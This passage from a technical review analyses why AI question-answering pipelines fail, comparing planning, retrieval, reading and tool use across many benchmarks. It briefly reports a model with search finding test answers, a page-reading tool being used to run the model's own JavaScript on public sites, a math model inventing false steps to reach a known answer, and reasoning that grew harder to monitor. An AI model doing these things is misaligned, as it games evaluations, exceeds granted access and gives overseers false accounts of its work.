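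Accuracy on multi-step questions rose for all 12 models, by 5.3 points on average. The base version of Llama 3.2 3B inflates that average because AutoRefine failed to train it. The other 11 models gained, on average, 4.1 points on multi-step questions and 1.2 points on single-step ones. Three Qwen2.5 models gained 2.5 to 3 points even on single-step questions, so some of the benefit probably came from the extra training examples rather than planning. Removing the reward for following the plan lowered accuracy on multi-step questions by 1.7 and 2.5 points in two 3B models.

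Plans helped, but the two versions of Qwen2.5 14B still correctly answered only about 44 per cent of multi-step questions and 56 per cent of single-step ones. Single-step questions require almost no planning, so many of the remaining failures must come from retrieval, reading or the strict scoring.

A needed passage can be missing because no query would have returned it or because the model never searched for it. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Retrieval Failure*, separated these causes by giving GPT-4o mini a checklist of open sub-questions that it had to clear before answering, while keeping the retriever and documents the same. Any passage the model found only with the checklist was therefore one the retriever could already return.

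On 1,000 MuSiQue questions, wrong answers caused by the lack of a needed passage fell from 382 to 234, but total wrong answers fell only from 551 to 533. Wei and colleagues take this to mean that the difficulty moved from finding evidence to judging whether it was sufficient.

Their labels exaggerate the shift. They counted a reasoning error whenever the model ticked off a sub-question too early, even if a passage was also missing, but had no such rule for the system without a checklist. Reasoning errors rose from about 50 to about 139. If all 139 also lacked a passage, 373 answers would have missing evidence, only slightly below the original 382. The accuracy figures don't depend on these labels. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the checklist raised accuracy from 59.8 to 74.3 per cent while the model read about the same amount of text. On HotpotQA, where most questions need only two facts, it added 1.2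 points. This is good evidence that losing track of the plan causes errors on some kinds of question.

Agents also often fail to find new evidence when they search for longer. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) found that missing evidence accounted for 52 to 64 per cent of errors in five of the six agents it studied. After an agent first found a document containing the answer, 58 to 74 per cent of its later search episodes added no new evidence. *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (2026) found a similar pattern in seven agents, which increasingly returned to documents they had already seen.

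### Handing the model the correct documents

Researchers can remove retrieval as a cause of error by giving the model every document it needs. *Fact, Fetch, and Reason* (Krishna, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) did this with FRAMES, 824 questions that each need 2 to 15 Wikipedia articles. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) did it with much harder search questions and a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

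| Test | Model | No documents | Own searches | Correct documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRAMES | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.8 | 66 | 72.9 |
| FRAMES | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 26.3 | Not tested | 66.5 |
| *BrowseComp-Plus* | GPT-4.1 | Not tested | 35.4 | 93.5 |
| *BrowseComp-Plus* | Qwen3 32B | Not tested | 10.4 | 83.3 |

In *BrowseComp-Plus*, giving the models the correct documents eliminated nine in ten of GPT-4.1's failures and about eight in ten of Qwen3 32B's. Most of the errors therefore arose before the models had the evidence.

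Some of those errors came from the retriever. Replacing a keyword retriever with a stronger one raised GPT-5's accuracy from 55.9 to 70.1 per cent. But with the same retriever, GPT-5 ran about 22 searches per question, GPT-4.1 about nine and Qwen3 32B fewer than one, even though the prompt told it to search. Setting gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to reason longer increased its searches from about two to 18 per question and its accuracy from 24.9 to 42.9 per cent. So part of the gap comes from failing to plan or persist. The supplied documents also narrow the problem, as the lists of facts from stronger models did, so they help by more than adding information.

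Krishna and colleagues directly observed a planning weakness when they had Gemini 1.5 Pro write five search queries in each of five rounds. Accuracy reached only about 52 per cent because the queries were too alike and the model kept searching in the wrong direction. Accuracy reached 66 per cent after they added examples of good search sequences and told the model to reason step by step and not repeat queries. That setting also returned ten documents per query instead of two, so the gain can't be attributed to the instructions alone.

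When models are given all the documents, their remaining errors come from reading, reasoning and calculation. About 80 per cent of Gemini 1.5 Pro's remaining errors on FRAMES were on questions that involved numbers, tables or a final conversion, such as writing a year in Roman numerals. A code interpreter would fix some of these errors, but another search would not. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, GPT-4.1 still got 6.5 per cent of the questions wrong. Human annotators confirmed that the documents contained the answers and blamed the model's reasoning. Qwen3 32B failed on 6 per cent of the questions because the documents were too long for its context window.

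Newer studies with real retrievers find more errors at the reading stage. In *PRISM* (2025), a system of several cooperating model calls, just over half of the wrong answers on MuSiQue came after the system had retrieved all the necessary evidence. Answers that didn't exactly match the reference counted as wrong, so some of these may have been correct but worded differently.

Mo, Mo and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering*, examined 6,401 search steps by GPT-4.1 mini on MuSiQue. In 30.7 per cent of steps, the model had not retrieved the needed passage. In another 27.3 per cent it had, but a judge model found that the retrieved text did not answer the sub-question. Mo and colleagues conclude that the facts were missing from the passages themselves. However, a stricter count in the same paper puts this second group at 598 steps, or about 9 per cent,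 so its size depends heavily on the definition. Even when a classifier judged that the model had the needed fact at every step, the final answer was right only 68.7 per cent of the time.

*DocScope* (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on long documents. It gave them first the correct pages and then descriptions of where the evidence was on those pages. It identified extracting the facts as the main obstacle.

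Diehl and Lim (2026), in *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction*, show that a single final model call can give the right answer despite earlier reasoning errors, as long as the system has collected the relevant evidence. Their system averaged 4.85 model calls per question, compared with 12.41 for Reflexion, a method that retries failed attempts. Later steps could not repair the mistake about Hugh Montgomerie because the wrong sub-question kept the system from collecting the document about his father's mother.

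*Sufficient Context* (Joren, 2024) found that Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 answered well when the documents contained enough information, but often gave wrong answers instead of declining when they didn't. Smaller models, by contrast, often invented answers or declined even when the documents were sufficient.

### When search makes answers worse

*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested two Qwen3 models with and without tools, and with and without thinking (a chain of thought before acting). The tools were web search, a Python interpreter and a file reader. The tests included GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that often need the web or an attached file. The table gives accuracy in per cent for a single model that uses the tools directly.

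| Model and test | Neither | Thinking only | Tools only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, GAIA | 4.8 | 8.5 | 15.2 | 21.8 |
| 8B, MuSiQue | 4.0 | 6.0 | 10.5 | 13.0 |
| 8B, AIME | 18.3 | 36.7 | 20.0 | 40.0 |
| 8B, GPQA | 44.9 | 50.0 | 39.9 | 45.5 |
| 32B, GAIA | 9.1 | 11.5 | 20.6 | 23.0 |
| 32B, MuSiQue | 7.5 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 15.0 |
| 32B, AIME | 21.7 | 45.0 | 28.3 | 45.0 |
| 32B, GPQA | 53.5 | 61.1 | 47.0 | 60.1 |

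Tools helped most on GAIA, thinking helped most on the AIME mathematics problems, and tools lowered both models' scores on GPQA's science questions. On MuSiQue, tools alone added half a point to the 32B model's score and thinking alone added 1.5, but together they added 7.5 points. MuSiQue's questions therefore seem to need both a plan and the facts, although the combined gain is only about 15 of 200 questions.

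The loss on GPQA is also small in absolute terms, about 10 of 198 questions for the 8B model. Żywot and colleagues attribute it to search results that displaced correct knowledge. In one of their examples, the 8B model had the right value for an identifier without tools, but with tools, a web search returned a different value and the system's code calculated a wrong answer from it. In another, the model gave up after its searches found nothing useful, although it had answered correctly from memory without tools.

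Search can make the model fail a question it would otherwise have answered correctly. Deciding whether to search and whether to believe the result is part of planning. In a version of the system where a planner handed tasks to separate tool-using models, letting the planner think first cut the number of tool calls on GPQA from 72 to 5, and accuracy rose from 42.4 to 58.6 per cent. But thinking also caused harm, because a planner with a strong but wrong belief sometimes wrote a query to confirm it, or decided without trying that a document could not be accessed.

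The size of the models that carried out the searches mattered little when the planner had thinking enabled. On GAIA, an 8B planner scored 23.0, 23.0 and 23.6 per cent with search models of 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters. Without thinking, it scored 7.9, 12.7 and 13.3 per cent, so larger search models seemed to only partly make up for a weak plan.

### Are tools needed at all?

Kannappan, CH-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Browsing Lost Unformed Recollections*, tested systems with and without tools on 573 tip-of-the-tongue questions, in which someone tries to name a half-remembered film, book or place. One user recalled a 2017 book whose cover showed a snowman looking over some mountains. People with a web browser answered 98 per cent of the questions correctly on their first attempt. The best system with tools answered 56 per cent correctly, and OpenAI's o1, without tools, answered 49 per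 cent.

Kannappan and colleagues conclude that tools brought only a marginal improvement of seven points, but that figure compares different underlying models. With tools, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 40 to 56 per cent in the best system, and GPT-4o rose from 38 to 50 per cent in another. Tools therefore helped both models considerably, though a stronger reasoning model gained about as much using only its own memory.

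That result is dated, but it shows that some questions that seem to need search mostly need better recall and reasoning. The model may have stored enough details about a book or film to identify it, even if the exact question appears nowhere online. Questions about places were the hardest, probably because text describes buildings and streets less fully. A model also can't recall events that happened after its training. Typing the question into a search engine and reading the first page of results found the answer only 4 per cent of the time.

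### Why these results don't transfer directly to text-only pipelines

The small searcher worked because it could read the answer in a retrieved passage. In a text-only pipeline, the model in that role has to recall the answer, and small models store far fewer facts, as Calderon and colleagues found. Without search, the size of the model that answers the sub-questions could matter as much as the size of the planner, so the result doesn't show that a text-only pipeline can use small models for every step except planning.

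Search also changes which errors remain. Suppose a pipeline fails 100 questions, 60 for lack of a fact and 40 because of a bad plan. If search fixes 50 of the missing facts and changes nothing else, planning now causes 40 of the 50 remaining failures, or 80 per cent, although the planner is no worse. A high planning share in a system with search may therefore be mainly the result of search supplying missing facts. The choice of questions also raises the planning share, since Cai, Zhao and Li excluded 256 questions that the splitter had answered without searching.

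Planning differs between the two settings. The successful splitter learned that Hugh's father was Alexander Montgomerie before it wrote its next sub-question. A text-only planner can also wait for the result of one call before planning the next, but that result comes from memory, and if the name is wrong, the rest of the plan will be about the wrong person. However, it can't be misled by an irrelevant passage or keep repeating a search, so it could not make some of the planning errors in this section.

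The test closest to a direct comparison comes from Żywot and colleagues, who removed only the web searcher from their 8B system and kept the thinking planner and the other tools. Accuracy on MuSiQue fell from 14.0 to 4.0 per cent, the same score as the 8B model with neither thinking nor tools. On those questions, the planner was good enough to make search useful but gave no gain when it could not look up the facts. On GPQA, the system answered three fewer of the 198 questions correctly after the same change.

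## Which tasks a pipeline without tools can cover

An 8-billion-parameter system lost its entire gain on MuSiQue without web search, but the largest current models store far more facts and can reason for much longer. Some developers publish a model's scores on the same benchmark with and without tools. The gap is the most direct measure of what a text-only pipeline using that model would lose.

### Scores with and without tools

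Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has the most such pairs. Its 2,500 questions span dozens of subjects, and some include images. The questions are meant to be hard even for specialists and not answerable by a quick web search. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, gives HLE pairs for three models. It also gives pairs for ArXivMath, which takes research-level mathematics problems from the abstracts of new papers, and Chartography, which tests reading values from unusual charts such as wind roses.

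The Decoder's *Anthropic ships Claude Opus 4.8 as a "modest but tangible improvement"* gives the pair of HLE scores for Claude Opus 4.8. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web page that copies part of another Anthropic system card, gives the pair for Claude Mythos Preview. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* lists DeepSeek's own figures for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model (anyone can download its parameters).

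| Model | Test | Without tools (%) | With tools (%) | Net share of failures removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | HLE | 42.7 | 60.0 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | HLE | 49.8 | 57.9 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5 | HLE | 56.6 | 63.6 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | HLE | 56.8 | 64.7 | 18 |
| Claude Fable 5 | HLE | 57.8 | 63.8 | 14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | HLE | 60.9 | 65.0 | 10 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | ArXivMath | 91.3 | 93.9 | 29 |
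| Claude Fable 5.1 | Chartography | 42.6 | 86.2 | 76 |

On HLE, models that scored higher without tools tended to gain less from them. This is probably because stronger models store more of the facts that weaker models have to look up, and make fewer mistakes when they calculate in text. The scores don't show which reason matters more, because Anthropic gave models web search, page retrieval and code execution together in its runs with tools.

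Fable 5.1 still failed 35 per cent of HLE questions with all these tools. Some of those failures may come from facts that the model searched for and did not find, or from wrong reference answers. But adding tools, as Anthropic set them up, fixed only about a tenth of the failures the model made without them. That figure probably understates the value of search on ordinary factual questions, because HLE was designed to exclude questions that a quick search can answer.

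DeepSeek-V4-Pro was 18 points behind Fable 5.1 without tools but only 5 points behind with them. This fits the earlier evidence that search can partly replace stored knowledge, but the two developers may not have used the same questions. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek's report on an earlier model, gives HLE scores for only the questions without images.

Tools made little difference on ArXivMath. Mythos 5.1 attempted 49 problems four times each and got 179 of the 196 attempts right without tools and 184 with them. Two problems could account for the whole difference. The score without tools may be a little too high, because the problems come from papers posted in June 2026, the month the model's training data ends, and Anthropic could not rule out that the model had seen some of the abstracts.

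Chartography gives the opposite result, even though every chart is in the prompt. Giving models a program for cropping the image and a container (an isolated workspace) for running code on it removed about three quarters of the failures for each of the three models that Anthropic tested. A text-only pipeline does not normally receive images, but the result suggests that having all the information in the prompt may not be enough, because the model also has to read it precisely. GPT-5.2 and o4-mini failed at this when they had to copy long rows of identical checkers.

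### Pairs that compare more than the tools

Comparing scores with and without tools isolates the effect of tools only if everything else stays the same. With tools, Mythos Preview could use up to three million tokens per question, and the system regularly condensed older text to make room, so part of its 7.9-point gain may come from working for longer. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic used no condensing and set the same one-million-token limit with and without tools, so its 4.1-point gain is a cleaner measure of what tools add.

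Safety filters can also change which model answers, because Fable 5 passes flagged questions to Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, recorded this in about 8 per cent of its tasks, mostly scientific questions from tests such as HLE and GPQA. The Decoder reported an HLE score of 53 per cent for Fable 5, while Anthropic's figure without tools is 57.8 per cent. This difference is larger than the gain that tools gave Fable 5.1, so comparing a score with tools from one source to a score without tools from another could easily give the wrong size for the effect of tools, or even the wrong sign.

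OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a score of 57.2 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, but no score without them. Fable 5.1 scored higher without tools. OpenAI reports each model's best score across effort settings, which control how long the model reasons, so scores in the same table can come from different settings.

A model that can search may find a test's answers as well as evidence. Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss HLE, had Claude Opus 5 check all the transcripts for copied answers, and marked the confirmed cases wrong. Copied answers seem to have little effect on scores once such checks are in place. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) found three more cases with a better detector, which lowered the score from 53.1 to 53.0 per cent.

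A tool meant only for reading web pages can also let a model execute code. In internal tests, Anthropic found that a model with such a tool could send its own JavaScript to public websites that would run it. Anthropic then limited the tool to addresses that had already appeared in the conversation. Researchers who want to compare search with code execution need the same restriction.

The software that runs the model can matter more than the tools. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5 scored 29.8 per cent in the standard test on GDP.pdf, a set of 100 tasks based on real PDF documents. It scored 72.7 per cent with Anthropic's own software and 87.6 per cent when it also had Python, although the scoring may have differed too.

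### Olympiads and research problems in text alone

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that a model had scored 35 of the 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Both models wrote their proofs in ordinary language, and OpenAI said its model had no tools or internet access. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's silver-medal system relied on Lean, a program that checks formal proofs.

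DeepSeek reached the gold-medal standard at the same olympiad with DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, an experimental variant released without support for tool calls. DeepSeek trained it only on reasoning data and penalised it less for long answers. *DeepSeek-V3.2* also reports gold-medal performance at two programming contests, the International Olympiad in Informatics and the ICPC World Finals. Those results are weaker evidence of what a model can do with text alone, because the judges run each submission and tell contestants whether it passed, which is outside feedback even if the model writes only text.

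The tool setting is unclear for some of the most striking scores of 2026. Mowshowitz lists 99.8 per cent for Mythos 5 and 96.7 per cent for Opus 4.8 on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, without saying whether the models could use tools. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and 96.0 per cent on the Diamond subset of GPQA. Its table marks HLE as run with tools and a screen-reading test as run without them, but gives no tool setting for FrontierMath or GPQA.

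Without tools, Mythos 5.1 scored 91.3 per cent on ArXivMath, GPT-5.6 Sol 86.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 66.0. The problems require only a final answer, so a model can sometimes get the right one with a flawed argument, whereas olympiad judges grade the proof.

Olympiad and ArXivMath problems require a model to find a method that the question doesn't supply, then carry out a long chain of correct steps. Current models can therefore plan and execute difficult work in text when the problem is self-contained. The results don't show that they can also find a route across a grid world or solve a long River Crossing puzzle, where a solver has to search through many similar moves and can't use a proof to shorten the search.

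### Recall without search

AA-Omniscience tests factual recall in 41 topics without search. A right answer adds a point, a wrong one subtracts a point and an abstention counts as zero. On the public part of the test, Mythos 5.1 had a net score of 0.57 per question. It abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers but also more wrong ones, so its net score was slightly lower.

Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5 a net score of 40 on its own scale, on which 100 would mean that every answer was right. According to The Decoder, the model's "hallucination rate" was 55 per cent, which means that it gave a wrong answer to 55 per cent of the questions it did not get right. If *c* is the share of right answers and partly right answers are rare, then

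*c* − 0.55 × (1 − *c*) = 0.40

This gives about 61 per cent right, 21 per cent wrong and 17 per cent abstentions. One of the strongest models of mid-2026 therefore failed to answer almost four in ten of these questions correctly from memory. The model was tested only without search, so these scores don't show how many of the failures search would fix.

The Decoder also reports that, among open-weight models, accuracy on this test rises strongly with model size. That fits the lower bound on the number of parameters a model needs to store facts. It also means the choice of model matters more when a text-only pipeline relies on recall than when it receives its facts in the prompt.

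In a pipeline, the balance between wrong answers and abstentions matters more than the net score suggests. A later call can treat an abstention as a gap, so the pipeline can report that it lacks a fact, but a wrong fact looks like any other result, and later calls build on it.

### Repairing errors without outside help

A text-only pipeline can use extra model calls to catch its own mistakes. It can sample several complete answers and keep the most common one, ask the model to criticise and revise its answer, or check the answer in a separate call.

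Voting on complete answers, which greatly improved text-davinci-003's results on GSM8K, works best when wrong answers differ from one another. A right answer that appears in three of ten samples wins if no wrong answer appears more than twice. Voting also needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers. Proofs and reports rarely match word for word, so a pipeline that writes them needs a checker instead.

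How much a checker helps depends on how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a pipeline keeps generating answers until the checker accepts one. Each new answer is right with probability *p*, and the checker accepts a share *a* of right answers and a share *b* of wrong ones. Among the accepted answers,

odds of being right = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *a*/*b*

The table shows the result for a model that is right one time in five.

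| Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 69% |
| 90% | 30% | 43% |
| 60% | 50% | 23% |
| 50% | 50% | 20% |

In the first row, the odds start at 1 to 4 and the checker multiplies them by nine, which gives 9 to 4. In the last row, the checker accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so it adds computation without changing the odds.

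Early models were poor at checking their own work. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Jie Huang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to review and revise their answers without outside feedback. Accuracy fell because the models changed more right answers to wrong ones than they corrected. Earlier studies had reported gains, but they used the reference answers to decide when to stop revising, which protected answers that were already right. Huang and colleagues also found that several copies of a model debating a problem did no better than a simple vote among the same number of answers.

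Two years later, models still had trouble finding errors. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, gave six models flawed step-by-step solutions to school problems (1,002 solutions) and competition problems (2,077), and asked for the first wrong step in each. The table shows the percentage of solutions in which each model found that step. Random guessing scored 18 per cent on the school problems and 10 per cent on the competition problems.

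| Model | School, no reference solution | School, with reference | Competition, no reference | Competition, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.5 | 63.6 | 39.3 | 43.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 49.9 | 62.4 | 24.1 | 39.5 |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 54.9 | 64.1 | 42.5 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B Math | 45.0 | 30.4 | 21.9 | 28.5 |

Llama 3.1 405B solves about 97 per cent of GSM8K problems but found only half of the errors in solutions to such problems. Across the six models, whether a model could solve a problem was largely unrelated to whether it could find the error in someone else's solution. The reference solution often used a different method from the flawed one, which made the two hard to compare. When the models first rewrote the flawed solution, keeping its method and correcting its mistakes, GPT-4o's score on the competition problems rose to 49.4 per cent and Llama's to 47.9 per cent.

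Rewriting did not help the Qwen model, which was trained to solve mathematics problems. In one example, it kept the original error and added false steps later to reach the known correct answer, although it could solve the same problem correctly on its own. A pipeline that asks a model to repair a solution and shows it the expected answer risks the same failure.

Srivatsa and colleagues also found that models placed miscalculations too early about as often as too late, but placed misunderstandings of the question much later than they occurred. A checker with this bias detects the consequences of a misreading and marks as wrong a later step that followed correctly from it. The same bias would lead a model that labels traces to undercount planning errors and overcount execution errors.

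The test is harder than a checker's job, which is only to notice that something is wrong. But every solution in it contained an error, so it doesn't show how often a model would reject a correct one. The six models also predate current reasoning models.

Training has improved self-review, at least for proofs. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained one model to find flaws in proofs, then used its verdicts to reward a second model for proofs that held up. The second model also learned to find and fix problems in its own proofs before submitting them, and it reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. DeepSeek used the same data and reward method to train V3.2-Speciale. Results from 2026 are more mixed for models without this training. Self-review lowered a small Llama model's score on HotpotQA but raised a large one's, and prompting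 stuck reasoning models with "Wait, is that correct?" helped them much less than giving them a relevant hint.

These methods can catch errors that are visible in the text, such as an invalid inference, a sum that doesn't add up, or a plan that omits a condition in the question. Voting can also correct a misreading if the model usually reads the question properly. None of these methods can supply a missing fact. If the model's parameters contain nothing about Berlin's latitude, a checker with the same parameters should be no more likely to accept 52.5 degrees than 51, so its verdict doesn't change the odds that an answer is correct (*a* equals *b* in the formula).

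A checker based on a different model may have stored the missing fact. This adds knowledge to the pipeline, but the pipeline still fails on anything that neither model has stored. It can still recover facts that a model has stored but not recalled. Repeated sampling can also reveal that a fact is missing, if the model gives a different figure each time. The pipeline can then decline to answer, which avoids a wrong answer without producing the right one.

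### Sorting tasks by what they need

| The task needs | Can a text-only pipeline do it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Only what is in the prompt | Often, with a strong model | An olympiad proof |
| Common knowledge as well | Usually, if it asks for the facts one at a time | The northernmost founding capital |
| Rare, recent or private facts | Only if someone puts them in the prompt | A patient's latest blood test |
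| Long exact computation | Sometimes, at a high cost | The 20-disk Tower of Hanoi |
| Information from a changing environment | No | Repairing a server that is failing now |

The olympiad and ArXivMath results are the evidence that a pipeline without tools can cover self-contained tasks, and the amount of text that fits in a prompt is no longer much of a limit. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3 per cent on a test of finding the right one of eight similar passages in texts of 512,000 to one million tokens, compared with 73.8 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A company could therefore give such a model a long contract in full and expect it to find the relevant clause. The exceptions are self-contained tasks that implicitly require a large search, such as finding a route through a maze, and those that depend on exact copying or measurement, as the checkers and the charts showed.

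For common knowledge, the main danger is that the model has stored a fact but does not recall it, which Calderon and colleagues found happens even in GPT-5 and Gemini 3. A pipeline can allow for this by using a separate model call for each fact. Small models call for more caution because they store far fewer facts.

Larger models can recall rarer facts, but no model can recall a fact from after its training ended. Fable 5.1's training data ends in June 2026, so the model was already missing about two months of facts when Anthropic described it on 1 September. Putting recent facts in the prompt can help a great deal, as it did on the Wikipedia questions in TRACK.

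A text-only pipeline with a known method can complete a long computation, as MAKER did. The usual reason to add code is to make the job cheaper, but code becomes necessary when the calculation would take an unreasonable number of model calls. The small gain from tools on ArXivMath suggests that much research mathematics doesn't need brute force.

ProgramBench is a clear example of a task that depends on observing an environment. The model receives a compiled program and its documentation, and must write source code that behaves the same way. More than 247,000 automatic tests compare the two programs. Fable 5.1 passed 87.6 per cent of the tests in a workspace where it could run the original program. A text-only model could write code from the documentation, but it couldn't observe what the program does in cases the documentation leaves out, or run its own code to find mistakes.

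Many tasks belong in more than one row. A medical summary might need a patient's record, common knowledge about drugs and one dose calculation. If the hospital puts the record in the prompt, a strong model can handle the rest, though the dose is worth checking with a calculator because a wrong dose could harm the patient.

### Runs to make before blaming the plan

Researchers need to test the other causes before claiming that a pipeline fails mainly because of its plans. They can supply or withhold each of three things (a correct plan, the needed facts and a code interpreter), which gives eight combinations.

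| Run | Correct plan | Needed facts | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | No |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| D | No | No | Yes |
| E | Yes | Yes | No |
| F | Yes | No | Yes |
| G | No | Yes | Yes |
| H | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The gain from A to B shows how many failures a correct plan fixes alone. The gain from G to H shows how many it fixes when the pipeline already has the facts and can run code. The two gains can differ a lot because the effect of each ingredient depends on which others are present. The claim that most failures are planning failures requires B to fix more than half of the failures in A. If only the gain from G to H is large, the results support a weaker claim, that planning would become the main problem once the pipeline had the facts and could run code. C and D give the corresponding figures for facts and calculation. Failures that remain in H have other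 causes, such as misread questions, invalid inferences, formatting or wrong reference answers.

Every run should include all the problems, not just those the pipeline failed at first. If a pipeline solves each of 100 problems half the time, one run fails about 50 of them, and rerunning those 50 with nothing changed would solve about 25. Giving the pipeline a correct plan for only the failed problems would therefore make the plan appear to fix those 25. Repeating run A shows how large this effect is.

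Small samples can mislead as well. Suppose B solves 15 problems that A failed and fails 8 that A solved. If the plan made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still occur about one time in five. For a split of 30 to 10, the chance would be about one in 450. Authors should therefore report both the number of problems gained and the number lost.

The plan should name the subgoals and their order without giving any results, and someone should check it by hand. The list of facts should include some true statements that the problem does not need, so that the model still has to choose the relevant ones. The interpreter should have no internet access, or the model may use it as a search engine. All eight runs should use the same model version and token limit, without automatically switching to another model. An unrelated plan of the same length is a useful control for the effect of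 extra text.

Run C stands in for a perfect search, so authors deciding whether to buy a search engine would also need a run with that engine.

Reading traces cannot replace these runs, and it may be getting less reliable. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, partly because Astra can solve problems with fewer written steps. With fewer steps, a reader looking for the first bad one has less to examine.

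The results also go out of date quickly. Tools added 8.1 points to Opus 4.8's score on HLE and 4.1 points to Fable 5.1's. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version ten weeks after the 5.1 system card. A pipeline's developers should repeat at least runs A, B, C and E whenever they change the model, since the new one may have facts that the old one lacked.
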